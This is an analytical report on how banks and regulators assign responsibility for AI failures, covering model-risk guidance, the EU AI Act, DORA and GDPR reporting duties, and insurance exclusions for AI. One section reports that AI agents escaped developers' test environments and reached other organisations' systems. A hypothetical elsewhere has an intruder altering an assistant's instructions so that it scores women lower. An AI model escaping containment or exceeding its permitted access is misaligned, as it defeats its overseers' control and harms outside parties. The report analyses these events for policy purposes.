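In a letter dated 23 September 2026, a group of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, led by Letitia James of New York, asked Congress to regulate AI. Twenty-six of them signed it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). They wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (quoted in Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). They were responding to reports that AI agents had escaped from their developers' test environments.

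*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), a report in American Banker, describes the attorneys general's letter and the banking regulators' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance as moves in opposite directions. That fairly describes their attitudes, but the proposals concern different things. The attorneys general want safety rules for the most advanced AI systems, and such rules could make a vendor's model safer without settling who at a bank should check its answers.

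In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. Harker's tools are less useful than they appear if examiners can ask about a chatbot but must meet a high standard before criticising the bank.

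### Canada, Singapore and the UK

CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. Supervisors in Canada, Singapore and the UK have all chosen to include AI, though in different ways.

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. It defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, expressly including AI and machine-learning methods, that processes input data to generate results. "Results" is much broader than "quantitative estimates", so it can include a chatbot's answer about repayment charges.

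The Monetary Authority of Singapore wrote separate guidelines for AI instead of extending its existing approach to models. It published a draft in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft covers financial institutions generally and applies to generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and judge the importance of each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The authority proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final version.

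The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out model risk principles that took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The definition of a model closely follows the American one of 2011, but the output may be qualitative. This removes the main obstacle to treating a chatbot as a model, although the statement does not mention chatbots.

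| Country | Approach | Would a chatbot's written answers be in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Model risk guidance, with a separate OCC framework for examiners | Not under the guidance, but the OCC framework covers customer service |
| Canada | Model risk guideline that names AI, from May 2027 | Yes, on the ordinary reading |
| Singapore | Separate AI guidelines, in the draft of November 2025 | Yes, generative AI is named |
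| UK | Model risk principles with a broad definition | Yes, if the bank is one of those covered |

UK regulators also rely on general duties, including senior managers' personal accountability. Officials at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person check an AI system's work (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

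A bank using the same assistant in Toronto would have clearer guidance than one in New York. From May 2027, the bank would have to list the assistant with its other models, and its model risk group could not easily refuse to review it on the grounds that it produces sentences. But the group would still need staff who can test a chatbot, and if the bank has already signed a vendor contract that doesn't require notice of updates, the supervisor's definition of a model would not change that.

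## One AI incident under several European reporting laws

Guidance on models affects which of a bank's teams reviews an AI system before anything goes wrong. Reporting laws apply afterwards, and they can give a harm an owner, at least temporarily, because a bank that has to report to an authority by a deadline must assign someone to write the report. Three EU laws could apply to an AI failure at a bank. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are, DORA covers technology in finance, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data.

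### The three duties

| | AI Act, Article 73 | DORA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident or malfunction of a high-risk AI system | An unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services | A security breach that exposes, alters, destroys or loses personal data |
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The event affects a critical service and also passes one of two further tests | Every breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
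| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; a second report 72 hours later; a final one within another month | 72 hours, where feasible |
| Who reports | The system's provider | The bank, even if a supplier caused the problem | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data |
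| To whom | The market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor when a bank uses the system to provide financial services | The financial supervisor | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented language model would therefore probably be the assistant's provider, while the vendor would be the model's provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

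Under DORA, an incident that affects a critical service is "major" in either of two cases, as DORA Docs' *Incident classification* explains. One is that somebody maliciously gained access to the bank's systems and data losses may follow. The other is that the incident meets at least two of six thresholds, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out:

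- **Clients:** more than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000 people (similar limits apply to counterparties and transactions).
- **Reputation:** for example, press coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical function.
- **Geography:** an impact in two or more member states.
- **Data:** a loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the bank's business or its ability to follow the rules.
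- **Cost:** more than €100,000, including compensation to customers.

### The bank assistant under each law

The assistant that misinformed 4,000 borrowers about repayment charges would not trigger Article 73. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but this one only answered questions about loans that borrowers already had. Even if it were high-risk, €45 per borrower would be hard to describe as serious harm to property.

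The GDPR would not require a report either. The assistant gave all the borrowers the same wrong answer, and although their conversations with it contain personal data, nobody lost, altered or exposed that data.

DORA comes closest to requiring a report. The error lasted seven weeks and cost €180,000, so it meets the thresholds for duration and cost, and lending would probably count as a critical service because supervisors oversee it. It is uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a technology incident. The bank's IT staff could argue that no system's security was compromised, since the assistant stayed online and did what the vendor had built it to do. But EU law defines the security of a system to include the integrity of its data and services, and DORA covers failures that involve no attacker. The broader reading seems better, because an assistant that misstates loan terms is not providing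 the service the bank intended. Still, a bank that decided not to report would have a respectable argument, and no one else would review that decision unless a supervisor asked.

The case meets none of the three laws' conditions if the bank catches the error at the end of the first week. By then the assistant has misinformed roughly 570 borrowers, at a cost of about €26,000. If 50,000 people use the assistant, all in one country, and nobody complains, the incident meets only the duration threshold, so it is not major even on the broader reading of DORA. The bank would still have to log it internally if it counts as a technology incident.

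If the bank refuses to honour the promise and charges the fee, its costs fall to almost nothing and the cost threshold is no longer met. But if 100 borrowers complain, the incident still meets two other thresholds, one for repeated complaints from different clients and one for an error that lasted more than a day. DORA can therefore cover a harm to customers that the bank's loss records would leave out, if the customers complain.

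DORA also requires a bank to add incidents together if they happen at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause. An assistant that makes 300 separate mistakes a year, each costing €600, would reach about €90,000 in six months, just below the cost threshold. Because the root cause only has to be apparent, staff can group the assistant's mistakes without first proving what they have in common.

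### A version that meets all three

An incident would trigger all three laws only if the assistant were used for something more serious. Suppose the bank uses it to assess loan applications, which makes it a high-risk system. An intruder breaks in, copies 4,000 applicants' income records, and changes the assistant's instructions so that it gives women lower scores.

The theft of the records is a personal-data breach. The break-in is a major incident under DORA, because it was malicious, affected lending and may lead to data losses. The discrimination breaches duties that protect fundamental rights, so it is a serious incident under the AI Act once the rules on high-risk systems apply.

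If the bank discovers all of this at 09:00 on a Monday and classifies the incident as major at 13:00, the first DORA notice is due at 17:00 that day. The GDPR notification is due at 09:00 on Thursday. The second DORA report is due at 17:00 that Thursday if the bank sent the first notice at 17:00 on Monday. The AI Act report is due on the Tuesday of the third week, and the final DORA report is due within a month of the second one.

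*Article 73 reporting of serious incidents* quotes a provision under which some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law only have to report breaches of fundamental rights. If DORA counts as equivalent, the bank would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act but not, for example, serious harm to property.

The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats an indirect causal link between the AI and the harm as sufficient, according to the consultants Seghir and van den Broek. The bank could therefore have to report even if the assistant only recommended refusals and a loan officer made each decision.

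### Several incident types or one question

A bank can select more than one type for the same incident in its DORA reports. The choices are cybersecurity-related, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related and other. For the break-in, the bank could select "cybersecurity-related", and also "process failure" if nobody had checked changes to the assistant's instructions. For the original error, it could select "system failure" and "process failure". When it records the loss, however, it must choose a single category.

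The final report also has a field for root causes, and the bank can again select several. A supervisor could use these fields, but not the loss categories, to count major incidents in which a process failed and nobody attacked the bank. However, none of the incident types is specific to AI.

The first yes-or-no question under the GDPR is whether there was a notifiable breach, and under Article 73 of the AI Act it is whether there was a serious incident. Any one of the four kinds of harm listed in the AI Act is enough, and the Act does not rank them by severity, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes. These tests are a sensible way to decide whether an authority needs to know, but they are less helpful inside the bank, where the data protection officer, the security team and compliance may each answer a different question. All three can correctly answer "no" and close the file,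 and there is still nobody to check the assistant's next update.

DORA is only a partial exception, because a bank fills in the incident types after it has decided that an incident is major. If the bank later concludes that the incident never met the thresholds, it must tell its supervisor, according to the reporting rules in Glama's *DORA ITS incident forms*. This is better than silently dropping the case, since the supervisor can disagree.

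### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Two pieces of EU legislation share the name Digital Omnibus. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The other is a wider proposal on data, privacy and cyber reporting, which the EU has not yet adopted. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the new dates for the AI Act.

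| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices (with a newer ban on "nudifier" apps from 2 December 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit and employment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

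The chatbot rule is the most relevant to the bank assistant today. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but must still disclose their chatbots to customers. The bank could comply fully with the chatbot rule and still give 4,000 borrowers the wrong answer about their loans.

It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Article 73 is in a later chapter and is not in the amended list of dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it should have applied from 2 August 2026. But the duty covers high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them. The most natural reading is that Article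 73 is in force for banks but covers no systems until December 2027.

Another of the postponed rules requires an organisation that uses an outside provider's high-risk system to tell the provider about a serious incident. Until the rule applies, a bank that finds a fault in a credit-assessment system it bought will have to depend on its contract, or on goodwill, to get word of the fault to the people who can repair it.

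### AI agents that got out of tests

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The main reporting duty here is Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The vendor of a bank's AI assistant may have this duty even when the bank has none.

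The case for an exemption rests on two provisions. The Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the companies' tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, but he doesn't think the question is settled (interviewed in Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

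The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Lexis+ notes that the Commission also recognises in a paper that some duties apply during development. For example, a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which can happen well before release.

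The first exemption looks weak for these companies, because a model they intend to sell is not solely for scientific research. The second is a better defence. The notification rule shows that at least one duty begins before release, but not that all of them do.

*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", which also supports the Commission's side. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, with human participants and an authority's prior approval, and nobody planned for the agents to leave.

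Even if the Act applies, a company has to report only serious incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the best-known of these incidents arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

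OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office but not two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed one of the unreported incidents. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

The AI Office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

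Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a vendor reports incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Article does not require the vendor to inform its customers, so a bank could go on renting a model without hearing about an incident that its vendor had properly reported.

### Whether several supervisors are too many

Companies complain that overlapping reporting duties take up time they need to deal with the incident. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes the result as a compliance headache in the hours and days after a cyber incident. The break-in example supports this complaint, since the bank owes two authorities separate reports on the same Thursday. If only one report describes the break-in as contained, the bank will have to spend more time explaining the difference.

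But the break-in also shows why one report would not be enough. A resilience supervisor would ask whether the intruder was out and lending had resumed, and a data protection authority would ask about the 4,000 income records. Neither would necessarily ask about the women the assistant marked down, and a bank that reported only under DORA might restore the system without reopening their applications. Each authority, like each of the bank's own risk teams, examines something different, so removing one reporting duty would leave a gap.

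The number of supervisors makes almost no difference to whether the original error is noticed. The error fails the AI Act's test because of the assistant's purpose and the GDPR's because no personal data leaked. A fourth authority with another unrelated condition would have missed it too.

The complaint about confusion is therefore a strong argument for common forms and deadlines but a weak one for fewer supervisors. Banks may also face less overlap than three laws would suggest, because the financial supervisor would normally receive both the DORA and the AI Act reports.

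### Attempts at a single report

The wider Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would report once, and the system would pass the information to each authority that needs it. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* calls this "report once, share many". The Omnibus would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 hours to 96.

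The EU has not agreed on this yet. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Dutch government's *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament dated 2 November, describes that position as a mandate for talks with the European Parliament. The entry point would start at least 18 months after approval, and the Commission could add six more months (Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*). If the EU approved it in January 2027, banks could use it in July 2028 at the earliest.

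The Commission's proposal also leaves out the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's list of the laws it would cover includes DORA and the GDPR, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* says that AI incident reporting is not yet included. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade group DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to add it. Without that change, the bank in the break-in example would send two reports instead of three.

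CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, objects to a single entry point for the whole EU, arguing that it could weaken the relationship between operators and their national authorities and make the reporting system less resilient. The concern about resilience is reasonable, because a failure of the entry point during a large attack could stop everyone's reports at once. National platforms are an alternative. Luxembourg has one that can serve several laws and regulators. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) includes the GDPR among the platform's planned uses, but not DORA or the AI Act.

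With its common reporting framework, the OECD is trying to standardise what reports contain rather than where organisations send them. If regulators in different countries adopted its 29 criteria, a bank could describe an incident once and reuse the description, and researchers could compare cases across borders. The Commission has shown some interest. Its draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with international initiatives such as the OECD's incident monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

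The framework is broader than the three laws in one useful respect. The OECD's definition of an AI incident resembles the AI Act's list of harms but does not require a high-risk system, and it has a separate, stricter term for serious incidents. The bank assistant's error could therefore count as an ordinary AI incident because it cost people money. But the framework is voluntary, so the bank would have no deadline for assigning someone to report the error. The framework also doesn't determine whether a wrong answer about a fee is a technology incident under DORA, which is most likely to determine whether the bank's supervisor hears about it.

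## Insurance policies and AI losses

Disputes over insurance claims may reveal gaps between risk categories that risk teams could otherwise ignore for years. Companies buy separate policies for different kinds of loss, and each policy has a trigger, an event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. When a company files a claim, the insurer has to decide whether the loss meets the trigger, and the company can go to court if the insurer decides it doesn't. By contrast, a bank that decides not to report an incident may never have to explain why.

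### Four policies and one wrong answer

Four kinds of policy could matter to the bank whose assistant misinformed 4,000 borrowers about repayment charges. The table is based on typical policies with no exclusion for AI. It includes both the original error, which followed a vendor's update, and the variant in which an outsider plants the false statement in a document.

| Policy | Usual trigger | Would it pay for the plain error? | Would it pay if an outsider planted the statement? |
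|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A breach or attack, such as data theft or ransomware | Probably not, because nobody broke in | Perhaps, if the outsider broke into the bank's systems |
| Professional liability | A client's claim that the firm's mistake cost them money | Perhaps, if borrowers make a claim | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Directors' liability | A claim against managers over how they ran the firm | Only if somebody sues the managers | Only if somebody sues them, for example over weak security |
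| General liability | An accident that injures people or damages property, or certain other wrongs such as defamation | No, because the borrowers lost only money | No, for the same reason |

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, fits best, but the bank may have weakened its claim by honouring the promise to its customers before anyone sued. Liability insurers normally pay for claims that other people bring against the policyholder, and they often refuse to reimburse money that the policyholder paid out without asking them first.

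The deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, so its effect depends on how losses are grouped, as with the bank's loss records. With a deductible of €50,000, the insurer pays €130,000 if the borrowers' demands count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 4,000 claims of €45. A large bank may have agreed to a deductible above €180,000, and would then bear the whole loss even if the policy covered losses of this kind.

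An insurer could also object that a chatbot made the mistake. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe a report in which the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, argues that traditional E&O policies were meant to cover human error, not algorithm failures. That fairly describes what insurers intended, but a borrower has the same complaint whether a clerk or a chatbot misinformed her.

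Directors' liability cover has the vaguest boundary. A specialist quoted in Insurance Business' *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* says "almost any claim" could trigger it, because someone in management decided to use the AI. But nobody is likely to sue a bank's directors over €180,000.

The outsider's involvement matters most for the cyber policy. *Gallagher Re* (2026), a Captive.com summary of an insurance broker's research, distinguishes AI as a means of attack, which cyber insurers may cover, from AI as a source of liability, which they often do not. If the outsider broke into the bank's document store, the cyber insurer might pay for the investigation but refuse to cover the €180,000, arguing that this loss came from what the assistant told people. If the statement was on a public website that the assistant searched, there was no break-in at the bank.

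The bank could try to recover the money from its vendor. Insurers sell a version of E&O cover for technology suppliers, so the vendor's insurer might contribute. But standard contracts cap a vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). If the bank pays €5,000 a month, it could recover at most €60,000 and would still be €120,000 short.

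### Silent cyber

Insurers have already had a similar problem with cyber losses. The law firm Covington explains in *The Noise About Silent Cyber Insurance Coverage* (2020) that many traditional policies cover a given type of loss from any cause the wording does not exclude. If a hacker caused a fire, a property insurer might have to pay, even though the policy never mentioned hackers and the insurer had not charged for the risk. Insurers called this "silent" or "non-affirmative" cover.

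In January 2019 the UK's insurance supervisor told insurers to plan how to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. On 4 July Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business, went further and required every policy to explicitly include or exclude these losses (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). The rule applied to property damage policies from 1 January 2020. Marsh's *Silent Cyber* lists three later phases for other types of insurance, starting in July 2020, January 2021 and July 2021. Policies that protect banks against crime had to change too, and the Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses for them in June 2020, in *Cyber Risks Endorsements (For use with Bankers Blanket Bond and Crime Policies)* (2020).

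According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the industry responded to silent cyber with many exclusions and "a booming market in dedicated cyber products". Lloyd's had asked insurers only to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses, so an insurer could comply by excluding them all. Even the exclusions helped buyers, who could now see what cover they lacked and shop for it.

Insurance policies can each be clearly worded and still leave a loss uncovered. Lloyd's defined cyber risk to include accidents and omissions, whereas a bank's information security team usually looks for an attacker. If the bank's professional liability insurer excludes cyber losses and defines them as broadly as Lloyd's did, it might refuse to cover the assistant's error because a software update caused it. The cyber insurer might refuse the same claim because there was no breach, and both could be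 reading their contracts correctly.

### The new AI exclusions

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, a situation insurers now call "silent AI". The main change in the US came in July 2025, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO) published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. ISO drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it "arises out of" generative AI |
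|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer might argue that a credit-scoring model creates a response when it returns a score, although few people would call it generative.

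These three forms would not affect coverage of the bank assistant's error, because general liability insurance already did not cover it. An exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley is a greater threat to the bank. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies to directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies and excludes claims over AI-generated content or any breach of duty in the use of AI. A bank with that clause in its professional policy would lose its best chance of an insurance payment.

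Most triggers describe an event or a harm, but the new exclusions describe a cause. The law firm Shumaker writes in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that businesses ask whether there was a breach or an injured customer, while insurers may increasingly ask whether AI contributed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) includes a researcher's example of minor AI use, in which a builder uses AI for one estimate and does everything else by hand. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

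Insurers have good reason to be cautious because many of their clients rent the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, and each has a 1% chance a year of a €180,000 loss. The expected cost is €1.8 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never pay for more than 20 of them in a year, or €3.6 million. If one vendor's update causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €180 million in the other. The average is the same, but a small insurer could not survive a €180 million payout.

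It is hard to tell how many policies now exclude AI. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, according to Rosanes. Of these, 2,369 were in force. But one insurer can file in dozens of states, and a filing allows the insurer to use the wording without requiring it to. A vice president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms. AIG, Great American and Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI, according to S&P Global.

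A think tank found in September that most insurers' policy wording still did not address AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). But Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adding explicit cover.

### Policies written for AI

Risk & Insurance lists three specialist products. Munich Re's aiSure backs guarantees about an AI system's performance. Armilla's policy, launched in 2025 with support from the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality. Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, focuses on lawsuits against larger companies that use generative AI.

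A performance guarantee might suit the bank assistant best, if the bank and the insurer had agreed beforehand on an acceptable rate of wrong answers. Testudo's product would be less useful unless the borrowers sued.

Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms, whereas no "admitted" product replaces the AI cover that insurers are removing. Admitted insurers hold a licence from a US state, and small firms most often buy their policies from them. Specialist AI cover exists, but a builder's usual insurer may not offer it.

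### What courts have decided

No court had issued a leading decision on the new AI exclusions by July 2026, according to a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal. Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025) reports that Testudo said in 2025 that insurers were increasingly disputing AI-related claims in court, but it does not name a case.

The closest ruling concerns social media. In February 2026 a Delaware judge held that insurers need not pay for Meta's defence against lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. Meta's general liability cover required an "occurrence", roughly an accident, and the judge found that the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct (order quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, questions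 why deliberately designing software should differ from deliberately designing any other product.

An insurer could use this reasoning against a company that designed a chatbot to keep users talking. The reasoning would be much weaker against the bank, which intended its assistant to give correct answers.

Policyholders also have arguments against a broad reading of "arising out of". According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, courts have refused to apply such phrases to claims only remotely connected to the excluded conduct, and an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. That should help the builder who used AI for an estimate unrelated to the accident, but it would not help the bank much, since the whole claim concerns the assistant's answer.

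### The 978% figure

Generative AI lawsuits in the US grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a paper that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published on 24 March 2026 after working with MIT and Testudo. American Banker's opinion piece on the model risk guidance cites this figure. Hill and Pocock argue in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* that AI creates liabilities that traditional policies may not cover.

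The paper's 978.1% increase from 2021 to 2025 is large partly because the starting number was small. Risk & Insurance reports just over 700 lawsuits from 2020 to 2025, with annual filings up 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. Together, these percentages imply that filings were about 2.9 times the 2021 level in 2023, 4.5 times in 2024 and 10.8 times in 2025. If filings did not fall in any year from 2021 to 2023, there were roughly 30 to 35 lawsuits in 2021 and 330 to 375 in 2025. An increase from 32 to 345 would match the paper's figure. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so almost any count of generative AI lawsuits would show steep growth from 2021.

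The total also depends on what counts as an AI lawsuit. *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), by the consultancy J.S. Held, records 42 new ones in the second quarter of 2026. That rate would produce 168 a year, about half of Gallagher Re's apparent figure for 2025. Testudo keeps a private database of such lawsuits and sells insurance against them, so it benefits if companies find the growth alarming.

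Even an accurate count would not show how many losses went uninsured. Patent and copyright claims make up 23% of Gallagher Re's cases, and many of those are presumably against companies that build AI. In a more relevant survey by Gallagher Re's parent company, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026). A substantial share was not fully covered, but the survey also shows that policies written without AI in mind often pay.

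### Whether an uninsured loss has an owner

If no insurer pays for the bank assistant's error, the €180,000 comes out of the bank's profits, and the bank still has to answer to its borrowers and supervisors. American Banker's article, which describes the exclusions and the caps in vendors' contracts, also concludes that accountability rests with the institution. So a risk that no policy covers still has an owner when the firm can afford its losses.

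Insurance would also have left the harm without an owner. An insurer takes on part of the cost of being held responsible for a harm, but the policyholder still has to detect and repair it. A fully insured bank could have even less reason to test its assistant after each update.

Insurers can instead encourage companies to assign responsibility for AI risks by setting conditions on coverage. A bank that bought Armilla's policy would have to give someone the job of arranging the model assessments. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that US insurers are giving up this influence by excluding AI when they could set standards for it. It also claims that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems too strong. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors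 reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, while exclusions were spreading through the policies they commonly buy. But some of them may have been unaware of the exclusions because they hadn't read their policies.

Insurance matters most to people harmed by firms that cannot pay for the damage. Suppose a small financial adviser with €1 million in assets uses an AI tool that loses its clients €5 million. Without insurance, the clients can recover at most €1 million. A €4 million policy could cover the rest. The adviser owns the risk whether or not it is insured, and may know this, but its clients bear most of the loss if it has no policy.

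Even a well-insured firm can leave its victims uncompensated. If the bank had refused to honour the assistant's promise, each borrower would have been €45 worse off. Liability insurance pays only when somebody makes a claim, and few people would hire a lawyer over €45.

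## Changing the categories or naming an owner

An insurance payout may cover part of the cost of an AI failure, but the bank still has to prevent the next one. It can try to do so by changing how it classifies harms or who has to act on them. The table shows how well each of nine remedies addresses the four ways a harm can lack an owner, assuming the bank adopts that remedy and changes nothing else.

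| Remedy | Missing category | Exclusion | Overlap | Powerless owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI category | Closes the gap for AI | Can bring an excluded system back into scope | Adds another candidate | No effect |
| AI flag | No effect | No effect | Makes the losses easier to find later | No effect |
| Several labels per event | No effect | No effect | Records the overlap without settling it | No effect |
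| "Other" category | Gives the harm a place in the records | Same | Lets staff avoid choosing | No effect |
| Classification by cause | Helps if the list includes the cause | No effect | Moves the dispute to causes | Shows what power the owner needs |
| Default owner for unclaimed incidents | Works | Works | Works once somebody has noticed the harm | No effect |
| Owner for each use of AI | Works for uses the bank knows about | Same | Same | Works if the owner can switch the system off |
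| Central AI team | Works if its mandate is broad | Same | Can help, or can become another team to wait for | Adds skills but no rights over vendors |
| Named executive | Works if the role covers all AI | Same | Can settle disputes | Adds authority inside the bank only |

Changing the categories does little when the owner lacks authority, because a new label does not give vendor management the right to delay an update. Any help also tends to come late, because staff classify a loss after somebody has noticed it. The whole €180,000 cost of the bank assistant's wrong answers built up in the seven weeks before anybody noticed the loss.

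Some respondents to the EBA's consultation pointed out that banks use a risk taxonomy to manage operational risk, not only to record losses. A manager who goes through the list each year asking what could go wrong might think of the assistant if the list includes AI. That could lead to a test before launch, but only if somebody has the job of running it.

### Cyber-attacks as a precedent

Banks have already had this argument about cyber-attacks. The Basel categories treat an attack as external fraud, which suits a hacker who steals money. A denial-of-service attack fits poorly, because the attacker floods a bank's website with traffic until customers can't use it but may take nothing. Risk.net's *Banks and Fed still stuck on cyber loss data sharing* reports that two decades after this problem arose, it was still making it hard for banks and regulators to measure cyber losses.

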